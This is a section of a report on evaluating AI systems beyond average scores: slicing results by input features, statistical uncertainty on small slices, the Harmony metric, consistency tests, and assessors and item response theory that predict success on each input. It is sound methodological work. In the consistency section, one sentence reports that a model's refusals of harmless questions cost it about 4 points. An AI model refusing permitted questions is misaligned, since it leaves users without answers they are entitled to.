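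*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, a shared archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. The researchers used it to examine a set of logic puzzles about which animals fear which. When they grouped the puzzles by the pattern of models' results, puzzles with the same answer tended to end up together. One group contained only puzzles whose answer was "sheep", and another almost only those whose answer was "wolf". Models' scores may therefore depend partly on which animals they tend to name, although the puzzles are supposed to test deduction.

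*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger archive that covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, but contributors can choose whether to include item-level results. Many entries also lack details of how the test was run. LLaMA 65B has scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU because evaluators used different testing software. Anyone who combines results from several sources could mistake such a gap for a difference between kinds of input. Item-level records can help to find the cause. When Batzner and colleagues repeated some of HELM's tests, they found that one model family's official zeros on a reasoning test came from empty outputs.

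The main objection to publishing test items is that developers may train on them. AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from an international group of government AI institutes, recommends withholding some items but warns that this will reduce the risk substantially only if the proportion withheld is large. An evaluator could also publish each item's result and feature labels without its text. Readers could still reweight the results to match their own inputs, but they could not check the labels or add new ones.

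### Choosing the features and building the test

The evaluator should choose the features before looking at the results, to avoid singling out groups of inputs on which the system did badly by chance. Past failures can suggest which features to choose. Burnell and colleagues mention an image classifier that seemed to recognise ships and horses but relied on backgrounds and on watermarks naming the picture's source. An evaluator who knew of this case could test each object against several backgrounds, with and without a watermark.

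Varying features systematically also separates their effects. Suppose nearly all of a company's questions about unusual contracts are long. If a model does badly on them, the company can't tell whether the subject or the length caused the errors. To find out, it needs to test the model on short questions about unusual contracts and long questions about ordinary ones, even if customers rarely ask them.

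A test with equal numbers of each kind of question also suits a wider range of readers. The company's original test had only 20 questions about unusual contracts, which is why model 1's reweighted accuracy had a margin of error of 4.9 points. With about 333 questions of each kind, that margin would fall to 2.4 points. For a reader whose questions matched the original mix, the margin would rise only slightly, from 1.9 points to 2.1.

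The company could then report model 1's results like this, showing the mean and the worst slice side by side, each with a 95 per cent confidence interval.

| Kind of question | Items | Accuracy | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, in the test's proportions | 1,000 | 89% | 87% to 91% |
| A: routine | 800 | 95% | 93% to 96% |
| B: several steps | 180 | 70% | 63% to 76% |
| C: unusual contracts (worst slice) | 20 | 30% | 15% to 52% |
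| D: other languages | 0 | Unknown | 0% to 100% |

The last row shows a gap in the test set's coverage, though slicing the score can't fill it. To reveal such gaps, the evaluator has to list the expected kinds of input before counting the items in each. Any kind that nobody thought to list will still be missing from the table.

### Automatic slice discovery

Software can also search for slices where a system does badly. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the task as finding a group of inputs whose average error exceeds the overall average by more than a set amount, and whose members are similar enough for people to interpret the group. The search should use data that the system didn't train on, because it may make almost no errors on its training data.

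Some methods search combinations of existing labels, such as "night" and "rain". The groups they find are easy to describe, but *VISLIX* (2025) notes that predefined concepts limit what such methods can find. Other methods convert each input into a list of numbers that represents its content, then look for clusters of similar inputs with many errors. *BehaviorBox* (2025) names George, Spotlight and Domino as examples, and says researchers have used them mainly on images and a few narrow language tasks.

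Like the subsets that OODSelect found, clusters come without a description, so someone has to work out what their members share. This takes expertise, and people may see the pattern they expect. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes asking a person whether selected examples belong to a slice and using the answers to find the rest of the slice. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses an additional model that works through named concepts, so its slices come with explanations. Training that model takes extra computing, and someone has to supply the concepts.

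Chosen slices are more useful to a buyer who needs to know how often a kind of input will occur, because the buyer can recognise those inputs. Automatic discovery is better for finding unexpected failures. An evaluator can combine them by writing a rule that describes a discovered cluster, such as "the question contains two dates", and testing the system on new items that fit the rule. If accuracy is also low on those items, the next report should include that slice.

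### Small slices and false alarms

Breaking a score down leaves fewer items behind each number, so each number is less precise. By the usual formula for a margin of error, a slice of 50 items at 80 per cent accuracy has a margin of about 11 points, so the system's true accuracy on that kind of input could plausibly be anywhere from 69 to 91 per cent. Many published slices are smaller still. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) notes that FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, spreads about 300 problems over 23 categories, some of which have fewer than three problems.

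The formula also makes scores on small slices look more certain than they are. In simulations with 100 items by Bowyer and colleagues, its 95 per cent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 per cent of the time. If a system gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives a margin of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which gives 84 to 100 per cent in that case and 67 to 89 per cent for 40 out of 50. The company's table uses Wilson intervals.

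With many slices, some will look bad by chance. Suppose a system is 80 per cent accurate on every one of 20 separate slices, each with 50 items. The worst slice will score about 69 per cent on average. If the evaluator tests each slice with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Dividing the 5 per cent risk among the 20 slices lowers that chance to about 5 per cent, but it widens the margin of error on each slice from 11 points to 17, which makes real weaknesses harder to detect. A reported worst slice therefore needs checking on fresh items, unless the slice is large or its deficit far exceeds its margin.

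### Harmony

In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) propose Harmony, a single number meant to express how well an average represents the slices it covers. For each model, they group a benchmark's items by how similar the model's predictions are, which produces between 2 and 20 slices. They then compare the model's accuracy on each slice with its overall accuracy.

If slice i has a share wᵢ of the items and an accuracy aᵢ, and the overall accuracy is μ, then

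Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ) / b)²)

pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / Σ wⱼKⱼ

Harmony = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log k

K is 1 for a slice whose accuracy equals the average and falls toward 0 as the gap between them grows. Each slice's p is its K times its share, rescaled so that the p values add up to 1. The last line is the entropy of the p values, a measure of how evenly they are spread, divided by its maximum for k slices. Harmony is close to 1 when many slices of similar size have accuracies near the average, and close to 0 when one slice's p is close to 1. The constant b sets how quickly K falls as the gap grows. It is either 0.02 or 1.4826 times the median distance between the slices' accuracies and their median, whichever is greater.

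Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured Harmony on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks with 36 models from five families, and found that it varied widely between benchmarks. They then removed items that were very similar to others, which usually raised Harmony by reducing the weight of over-represented slices. Accuracy stayed about the same on benchmarks that already had high Harmony, such as BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. It often changed by a statistically significant amount on low-Harmony benchmarks such as PubMedQA, which asks about medical research. The averages on those benchmarks had depended heavily on a few kinds of question. Part of the difference between the two groups may come from the procedure, which removed up to half of the items from low-Harmony benchmarks and as little as 5 per cent from the others.

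Harmony doesn't measure the size of the gaps between slices, as the company's two models show.

| | Accuracy on A, B and C | Harmony, original test | Harmony, equal numbers of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.95, 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| Model 2 | 0.85, 0.84, 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.26 |

On the balanced test, model 1 has much higher Harmony even though its accuracy varies far more, because b depends on each model's own results. Model 1's accuracies are so scattered that b is 0.37, and a gap of 35 points from the average counts as moderate. For model 2, b is only 0.02, so a gap of 10 points counts as extreme. Having just three slices exaggerates the effect, but a buyer should not choose between models by their Harmony. Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend Harmony as a supplement to accuracy and to results for each slice, and warn that a benchmark with high Harmony may still cover too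 narrow a range of inputs.

### Consistency on near-identical questions

Even a narrow category of input can contain questions that a system always gets right and close variants that it gets wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions meant to be easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout. Every model attempted every question six times.

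The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated a stricter score, the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86 per cent on this measure. A single error lowers the score sharply. If a model gives 23 correct answers out of 24 in a family, it scores only one third for that family, because four tries picked from the six on the missed question have a two-in-three chance of including the error.

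The two scores together show how a model's errors are distributed. A model with a 97 per cent chance of success on every try at every question would get 16 in a row only 61 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁶). A model that always succeeded on 97 per cent of questions and always failed on the rest, with the failures scattered at random, would complete 89 per cent of families (0.97⁴). The actual 86 per cent is closer to the second case, so the best models mostly fail repeatedly on a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions that it got right only some of the time.

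A small gap between models on a single try can become a large one when a user needs consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter score, though refusals to answer harmless questions accounted for about 4 points of the larger gap. The ranking of models also depended on the kind of question, as the stricter scores for three of them show.

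| Kind of question | Families | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and following rules | 40 | 98.3% | 83.3% | 93.3% |
| Reasoning and language | 18 | 88.9% | 83.3% | 83.7% |
| Position and space | 27 | 90.1% | 74.3% | 62.4% |
| Vision | 51 | 90.2% | 62.4% | 47.9% |
| All | 136 | 92.4% | 73.7% | 68.9% |

Fable 5.2 is ahead of Hydrogen overall but 10 points behind it on mathematics and rules, so a user who never sends pictures might prefer Hydrogen. However, the slices are small, so their scores are uncertain. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's score on reasoning and language has an interval from 72 to 100 per cent.

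People's sense of difficulty was a poor guide to where the models would fail. In the larger pool of candidate questions, people did best on vision (84 per cent correct), where the models did worst, and people did worst on mathematics and rules (76 per cent). Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. An evaluator who chose slices by what people find hard would tend to miss the models' weak points.

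These scores don't estimate performance on everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models got wrong, so models would probably do better on a random sample of easy questions. The questions weren't trivial for people either, who answered 90.8 per cent of the final set's original questions correctly without tools.

### Averages over several shifts

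A robustness score can hide the same kind of variation when it combines results from several distribution shifts. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) tested models that predict the paths of vehicles in traffic. It split about 45,000 recorded scenes in three ways, each time training on most and holding back an unusual group. The three groups were scenes with many irrelevant road users, scenes with a high potential for danger, and scenes with road layouts unlike the rest.

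Navarro and colleagues calculate a model's "quality" score by dividing a simple baseline's error by the model's error, so a score of 2 means roughly half the baseline's error. They average the score over familiar and held-back scenes, five measures of error and finally the three shifts. A model called Wayformer has the highest average, about 2.80, and a smaller one, AutoBot, scores 2.28. On the new road layouts alone, AutoBot scores slightly higher than Wayformer, 2.098 to 2.022. That difference may be noise, because they trained each model only once for each shift.

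Averaging over measures of error hides a larger difference. On the held-back dangerous scenes, Wayformer predicted a path within 25 centimetres of another road user's actual path in 6.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.2 per cent for AutoBot and 5.3 per cent for the simple baseline. Wayformer still has the highest quality score on those scenes because it predicts positions much more accurately.

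## Building a model that predicts success on each input

Splitting test results by several features at once soon leaves too few in each slice. An evaluator can get more from the same results by fitting a statistical model to all of them. The model estimates how success depends on an input's features, then predicts the result on any input whose features are known, including untested ones. *Training on the Test Set* (Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed, 2022) calls such a model an assessor and proposes that every AI system in use should have one.

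Only the assessor learns from the test. It trains on the system's results, and the system itself doesn't change. The paper's title sounds like a description of cheating because developers aren't supposed to train a system on test questions.

### From one average to a map of performance

An assessor is written R̂(r | π, μ), the estimated probability of result r when system π attempts instance μ. If r is 1 for success and 0 for failure, R̂(1 | π, μ) is an estimate of the per-instance performance ψ in Burden's formula. The published average is one number for the whole test, while the assessor gives a number for each input. Anyone can turn these back into an average for a mix of inputs q:

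estimated average = Σ q(μ) · R̂(1 | π, μ)

For a random sample of inputs from the intended use, the system's predicted average score is the plain mean of the assessor's predictions. The buyer doesn't need the correct answers to those inputs, or even to run the system on them.

An assessor predicts how well an AI system will do on an input before the system responds, whereas an automatic grader judges the answer afterwards. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) gives the example of predicting how safely a self-driving car will complete a particular journey. Similarly, if an assessor predicts that an AI system will answer a customer's question wrongly, a company could pass the question to a member of staff.

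### An example with steps

Suppose an evaluator tests a system on 700 problems that take two steps, 200 that take six and 100 that take ten. The system solves 667, 146 and 27 of them, or 84 per cent overall. These invented results closely fit the curve

probability of success = σ(4 − 0.5 × number of steps)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

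| Steps | Predicted success | Test mix | Harder mix | Mix with eight-step problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.953 | 70% | 20% | 25% |
| 6 | 0.731 | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| 8 (never tested) | 0.500 | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.269 | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Predicted average | | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

Reweighting the old results would also give 0.59 for the harder mix. The assessor improves on reweighting in the last column, because the test had no eight-step problems. Without a prediction for them, the buyer would know only that the average lies between 0.49 and 0.74.

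If the curve has the right shape, the 95 per cent interval for eight-step problems is about 0.43 to 0.57. Direct testing would need around 210 eight-step problems to be as precise. But most of the curve's precision comes from its assumed shape. If the evaluator assumes only that success never rises with the number of steps, accuracy at eight steps could be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.73. Testing 50 eight-step problems would reveal any large departure from the curve.

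The prediction for eight steps is interpolation because eight lies between six and ten, whereas a prediction for twenty steps would be extrapolation, with no results at higher step counts to constrain the curve.

### Records and features

Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022), in *Reject Before You Run*, built an early assessor for language models. The models had to reformat data, such as dates, after seeing zero to ten worked examples. The researchers collected results from four sizes of GPT-3 and 22 Google models. Each record contained a description of the system and the instance, and a score of 1 if the output matched the correct string exactly.

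The system's features included its size and type. The instance's features were the number of worked examples and 54 yes-or-no properties of each piece of text, such as whether it began with a digit. An assessor can use any feature available without running the system.

Zhou and colleagues trained the assessor on 194,000 records and tested it on 38,000 others. They kept all records of the same instance on the same side of this split. Otherwise the assessor could have learned from one model's result that an instance was hard, then received credit for predicting another model's failure on it.

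The assessor was a random forest that combined the predictions of 100 decision trees. On GPT-3's results, its AUROC was 0.916, compared with 0.929 for the probability GPT-3 assigned to its own output. Its Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probability and result (lower is better), was 0.135, compared with 0.110 for GPT-3's own probabilities. Predicting GPT-3's overall success rate for every input would have scored 0.239.

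The task probably made prediction easier than it would be on other tasks. The largest GPT-3 was 56 per cent accurate with one worked example and almost 90 per cent accurate with ten, so an assessor could predict success fairly well just from the number of examples.

Zhou and colleagues also tried skipping every input on which the assessor predicted less than a 1 per cent chance of success for GPT-3. This rule skipped 5,340 of about 24,600 inputs. GPT-3 had succeeded on 226 of the skipped inputs, or 4.2 per cent, so the assessor underestimated GPT-3's chances on them. The rule still saved a fifth of the computation and lost under 2 per cent of the correct answers.

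The 54 properties suited data formatting and would be of little use for other tasks. Evaluators can instead use an input's length, its words, an embedding (a list of numbers representing its content) or ratings of its difficulty. Length is easy to measure but is often a weak predictor of success. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) predicted whether a small mathematics model would solve each problem, with an AUROC of 0.61 using length alone and 0.64 using the words in the problem.

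*Beyond the high score*, a 2025 paper on multi-agent systems, notes that the most effective methods for training assessors don't show how each feature affects the result. It also warns that the weights in simpler models depend on which tasks the test happened to contain.

### One assessor for each system or one for many

An assessor trained on one system's results can learn its specific weaknesses, but it needs many results from that system. A shared assessor learns from many systems and can use what they have in common. In the GPT-3 study, adding the model's identity or size to the shared assessor's inputs raised AUROC from about 0.87 to 0.91.

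Pooling results from several systems can produce a better predictor even for a system with plenty of results of its own. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained one predictor on the results of several language models and compared it with predictors trained separately for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B. The shared predictor did better on both, and it also worked for models left out of its training. This is probably because language models tend to get the same questions wrong.

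A shared assessor also gives a useful starting point for a new system. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) starts with predictions based on earlier models' results and updates them after each answer from the new model. But a shared assessor may miss a weakness that only one system has. An evaluator can check for this by comparing predictions with results separately for each system, especially on the kinds of input that matter most to the buyer.

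### Fitting the model and checking calibration

Fitting the assessor requires a penalty for wrong predictions, and some penalties favour overconfident predictions. Suppose a system succeeds on 70 per cent of attempts at some kind of problem. If the penalty is the absolute difference between the prediction and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), it averages 0.42 for a prediction of 0.7 and only 0.30 for a prediction of 1. If the penalty is the squared difference, the averages are 0.21 and 0.30, so the true probability is the best prediction. A penalty with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both proper scoring rules, but the logarithmic score penalises confident errors more heavily.

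Romero-Alvarado and colleagues studied the related choice of which score to train an assessor on when results are a matter of degree. They trained 255 versions of tree-based models on each of 20 data sets in table form, ten with numerical answers and ten with categories. They then trained assessors to predict each model's score on new instances. One assessor learned the score of interest directly. Another learned a different score, and the researchers converted its predictions into the score of interest.

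Training an assessor on one measure and converting its predictions to the target measure often worked better than training it on the target directly. For models that gave probabilities for categories, training on the logarithmic score and converting to the quadratic score, a relative of the Brier score, ranked instances better on eight of the ten data sets. For numerical answers, training on an error measure that levels off for large errors also helped. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest that the largest errors are mostly random, so an assessor learns little when its training gives them a lot of weight.

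These improvements were in rank correlation, which doesn't measure how accurate the predicted values were. The finding also doesn't apply to pass-or-fail results, because converting a score with only two values adds no information. A proper scoring rule is still the natural choice for those results.

After fitting, the evaluator checks calibration on held-back instances. The usual method sorts predictions into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and compares the average prediction in each bin with the observed success rate. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of instances in each bin:

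ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |success rate in bin b − average prediction in bin b|

An assessor can have a low ECE on one mix of inputs and still predict the wrong average on another. In the steps example, an assessor that predicted 0.84 for every problem would be perfectly calibrated on the test mix, but it would also predict an average of 0.84 for the harder mix, where the true average is 0.59. The evaluator should also check calibration within each important slice, because errors that cancel out in one mix may not cancel out in another.

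### Item response theory

Exam designers have long used a similar model, called item response theory (IRT). Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker i an ability θᵢ and each question j a difficulty βⱼ:

P(i answers j correctly) = σ(θᵢ − βⱼ)

The steps example has this form, with an ability of 4 and a difficulty equal to half the number of steps. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies a similar formula, with a slope, to whole benchmarks. Longer versions of the Rasch model also have a slope, d, and some add a probability g of guessing correctly:

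P = g + (1 − g) · σ(d · (θ − β))

*Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) fitted the Rasch model to results from 172 language models on 217,268 questions from 22 data sets. The fitted model predicted a held-out fifth of the results with an average AUROC of 0.83. Adding slopes and guessing probabilities didn't help, probably because there were too few language models to estimate them well.

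In the Rasch model, a system with higher ability is more likely to succeed on every question. The Rasch model therefore can't represent the company's two models, one of which is better at routine questions and the other at unusual contracts. Adding slopes and guessing probabilities doesn't fix this, but giving each system several abilities does. When Truong and colleagues fitted a separate ability for each data set, AUROC rose to 0.87.

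Other models had already answered every question whose result was hidden. Like the Epoch index, IRT alone can't predict success on a question that no model has tried, because the question's difficulty is unknown. Finding the difficulty requires answers from many systems, and the work grows with every question.

A second model can supply the missing difficulty. Martínez-Plumed, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *When AI Difficulty Is Easy*, showed that ordinary regression models could predict IRT difficulty in several areas of AI. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, applied the idea to coding agents. They first fitted abilities and difficulties to past results, then fitted a linear formula that predicts difficulty from a task's features f:

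β̂ = w · f + b

The model predicted each task's difficulty from embeddings and a language model's ratings of the task, such as how much specialist knowledge it required. The Rasch formula then converted the predicted difficulty and the agent's known ability into a probability of success. The table gives AUROC on held-out tasks from four benchmarks. Two contain problems from real software projects, GSO tests whether agents can make programs faster, and Terminal-Bench tests work at a command line.

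| Benchmark | Agent's average success rate only | Difficulty predicted from features | Difficulty fitted to the held-out results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

The last column uses the same results it predicts, so it shows the most that this kind of model could achieve. Features recovered roughly a third to a half of the possible gain.

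A buyer should expect a somewhat lower AUROC, partly because these results combine many agents. Some of the AUROC comes from telling strong agents from weak ones, which is why the first column is well above 0.5 even though its method ignores the tasks. Someone who has already chosen an agent needs to tell easy tasks from hard ones, and the first column's method is no better than guessing at that.

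The features also drew on each task's reference solution and tests, which don't exist for a customer's new request. With ratings of the problem statement alone, AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.79. On two entire benchmarks excluded from the predictor's training data, the best AUROCs were 0.70 and 0.74.

Predicting for a new agent was easier. Ge and colleagues split an agent's ability into one part for its language model and one for its scaffold, the software around the model:

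P = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − β)

This gave an AUROC of 0.93 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.92 on Terminal-Bench for new pairings of models and scaffolds that had each appeared in other agents, compared with 0.85 and 0.84 for predicting each task's average success rate. A full run on SWE-bench Verified costs an average of $350 to $500, so even a rough forecast can save money. The formula assumes that no model works unusually well with a particular scaffold, and Ge and colleagues warn that this may stop being true as developers train models for their own scaffolds.

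### Gaussian processes

The logistic curve gives a definite prediction for any input, however unusual. A Gaussian process also gives a measure of uncertainty, which grows as inputs become less like the tested ones. It starts with a guess m(x) for each input x and a function k(x, x′) that says how strongly results on two inputs should vary together. After one result y₁ on input x₁, with noise variance s², the prediction and its variance for another input are

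prediction = m(x) + k(x, x₁) / (k(x₁, x₁) + s²) · (y₁ − m(x₁))

variance = k(x, x) − k(x, x₁)² / (k(x₁, x₁) + s²)

Suppose the initial guess is 0.70 everywhere, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The system then scores 0.50 on one kind of problem, and the noise in that score has a standard deviation of 0.10.

| Correlation with the tested kind | Prediction | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
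| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.20 |

A new result moves the prediction for a very similar kind of problem most of the way to that result, but barely changes the prediction or its uncertainty for a very different kind. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) uses this uncertainty to decide which ability to test next.

The variance depends on how similar the inputs are under the evaluator's chosen measure. Its formula doesn't include the result y₁, so a surprising result doesn't increase the uncertainty. If two questions use similar words but only one contains a trap, the Gaussian process can make a wrong prediction with low uncertainty.

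*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, estimates a model's average failure rate from very few tests. It uses Gaussian processes to predict the result on every input, then averages those predictions. In the main experiment, the researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1 per cent of the inputs in each of nine benchmarks.

When results from other models on the same inputs were available, the estimates missed the true failure rate by an average of 1.5 points across the nine benchmarks, compared with 6.7 points when using the failure rate in a random 1 per cent sample. With no earlier results for either the benchmark or the model, the process could use only the similarity of the inputs, and the average error rose to 7.1 points. It still beat random sampling on six benchmarks but did much worse on others, including an error of 26 points on a safety data set.

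Most of the method's strength therefore came from knowing which questions other models had failed, and a buyer with new inputs doesn't have that information. The choice of other models also mattered, because including ones that behaved differently from the target raised the error by up to 100 times.

### A system's own confidence

An evaluator can ask the system how likely it is to succeed instead of building an assessor, and this needs no training data. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes a typical procedure, in which a model answers a multiple-choice question, justifies the answer in at most 30 words and rates its chance of being right as a whole number from 1 to 100. The model gives this number with its answer, so the evaluator has to run the model to get it.

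*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their probability of success on each of 1,140 short Python programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate. The experiment excluded extended reasoning because a model could use it to solve the task before giving its estimate.

An evaluator can correct consistent overconfidence by comparing a system's stated probabilities with its test results, or by giving the probabilities to an assessor as another feature. Both methods need test results, so self-reports lose some of their advantage. A system's knowledge of itself may also add little, since *Generalized Correctness Models* found that it gave no noticeable advantage in predicting whether the system's answers were correct.

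Lugoloobi and colleagues used a simple linear formula to predict a model's success from its activations, the values its network computes. They recorded these after the model had read a question but before it began to answer. For the small mathematics model, this method achieved an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.61 using length and 0.64 using words. It requires access to the model's internals, which most buyers of commercial systems don't have.

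The linear formula also worked less well when the model reasoned for longer. As OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B went from low to high reasoning effort, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6 to 92.0 per cent, but the formula's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible formula reached 0.76 at high effort, so the activations still held some information that the linear one couldn't use. At every level of effort, the activations predicted this model's failures on a set of school competition problems better than difficulty ratings based on students' results did.

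### The limit set by a system's own randomness

If a system gives different answers to the same question on different attempts, no assessor can predict every result. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the variance of results into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance between repeated answers

An assessor can explain only the first part. In the steps example, the total variance on the test mix is 0.134, and 0.091 of that comes from differences between repeated answers to the same problem. Even an assessor that knew the exact success probability of every problem would have a Brier score of 0.091 and an AUROC of only 0.83. If the system always gave the same answer to the same question, a perfect assessor would have an AUROC of 1. It is therefore hard to judge an assessor by its AUROC without knowing how random the system's answers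 are.

An evaluator can estimate the lowest possible Brier score by running the system twice on each of several hundred instances and halving the share of instances on which the two results differ. In the example, the results would differ on about 18 per cent of problems, which gives an estimate of 0.09.

Repeated runs also allow a fairer test of the assessor. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) compares predictions with a system's average success on each instance over several attempts, which removes part of the randomness. If the true success rate is 0.7, the standard deviation of that average falls from about 20 percentage points with five attempts to about 6 with 50.

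Rare failures take even more runs to detect. A system that fails on 5 per cent of attempts at an input has a 77 per cent chance of passing five times in a row. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) therefore chooses which inputs with no failures so far to run again based on their similarity to other inputs.

Randomness matters much less for an average, because chance successes and failures largely cancel out. Over 1,000 problems from the test mix, it adds only about 2 points to the margin of error. An assessor that is often wrong about single inputs can still predict an average well, as long as it doesn't tend to overestimate or underestimate success.

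Choosing the better of two systems for each question is harder than predicting either one's success. When Wang compared pairs of models on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, differences between questions typically produced less than half as much standard error as variation between repeated answers to the same question. In such cases, differences between questions account for less than a fifth of the variance in the difference between the two models' results. Even a perfect assessor could explain no more than that, so sending each question to the model with the higher predicted chance of success will often make no difference to the result.

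## Testing the predictor on inputs unlike those it was trained on

An assessor learns from data, so a shift that makes an average score misleading can also make the assessor's predictions wrong. If only the mix of inputs changes, an assessor can correct for it. But if users send a new kind of input, the assessor's predictions are right only if the features that predicted success in the test still predict it. If they no longer do, this may not be visible in the test results.

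### Two assessors that agree on every tested case

In the steps example, the evaluator tested problems with two, six and ten steps, and the curve σ(4 − 0.5 × steps) fitted the results closely. For a problem with 20 steps, the curve predicts a success rate of σ(−6), or about 0.002. The evaluator could instead have fitted a decision tree, which sorts problems into groups and predicts each group's success rate. The tree would put every problem with more than eight steps in the same group as the ten-step problems, so it would predict 0.27 for a problem with 20 steps.

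The curve and the tree make almost identical predictions for two, six and ten steps, so they have nearly the same Brier score and calibration error on any sample of the test problems. But if half of a user's problems take 20 steps, the two predictions of the user's average differ by 13 points. Both predictions could also be wrong, because a system that starts writing a program when a problem gets long might solve most 20-step problems.

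*Does Bayesian Model Averaging improve polynomial extrapolations?* (2021) examines the same difficulty with curves fitted to a limited range of data. Statisticians often choose between such curves by their "evidence", a measure that rewards explaining the data well and penalises needless complexity. In one example, a degree-one polynomial had the highest evidence, but a degree-two polynomial predicted better outside the range. The paper calls evidence an incomplete guide to extrapolation, because the measure comes from data inside the range and assumes the curve applies equally well outside it.

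### Holding out whole tasks

Evaluators often train an assessor on a random part of the test results and check it on the rest. This measures only interpolation, because both parts contain the same kinds of input. To measure extrapolation, they have to hold out a whole task or benchmark, train the assessor on the others and compare its predictions with the held-out results.

In the steps example, the evaluator could hold out the ten-step problems and refit both assessors to the others. The curve would predict a success rate of 0.27 for ten steps, and the tree 0.73. The system solved 27 of the 100 ten-step problems, so this check favours the curve. The check is weaker evidence about 20-step problems, which are much further from the data. Ideally, the held-out task differs from the training tasks about as much as the intended use does.

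Research on routers shows that testing on a random split can overstate how well a predictor will do on new kinds of input. A router sends each question to one of several models, usually the one with the highest predicted score. *SeLMRoute* (2026) trained routers on the results of 20 small models on 15 data sets and tested them on a random 30 per cent of the questions. Its best router averaged 72.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 68.8 per cent for always using the best single model. A router given only the question's domain (mathematics, code, logic, knowledge or emotions) reached 71.1 per cent. Knowing which models did well in each domain was therefore enough for more than two thirds of the gain, but it doesn't help with a domain missing from the training data. When *SeLMRoute* held out whole data sets and domains, its router generalised to some new data sets but less well to new domains.

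In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026), no router beat the best single model on out-of-distribution questions when cost didn't matter. To beat it, a router has to find questions that the best model gets wrong and a weaker one gets right. The paper notes that some of these differences between models may be due to chance, since each model answered each question only once.

In *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, Shang, Tang and He (2026) trained predictors on each of 11 tasks from HELM and tested them on all the others. They used a form of item response theory that gives each model several abilities and estimates a question's demands from its text. Within a task, the method predicted well both which models would answer a given question correctly and which questions a given model would answer correctly. Across tasks, it often still distinguished stronger models from weaker ones,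 but its AUROC for distinguishing one model's successes from its failures was much closer to 0.5, the level expected by chance.

The predictions of which questions a given system will get right carried over worst, and these are the predictions a user needs after choosing a system. Shang and colleagues report the 90th percentile of AUROC across models, so the typical result was probably worse than the published figures. They warn against substituting such predictions for testing on representative data.

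### Predicting a new model from 100 questions

In *100 instances is all you need*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024) tried to reduce the testing an assessor needs for each new language model by running the model on only 100 reference questions. An assessor trained on earlier models' results then used the new model's 100 results and the features of any other question to predict whether the new model would answer that question correctly.

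On a random split, this worked about as well as assessors trained on thousands of the new model's own results. The researchers then tried seven splits that held out whole kinds of question, such as arithmetic, causal reasoning or law. Predictions generally got worse, and on some splits even the assessors trained on thousands of the new model's results did poorly.

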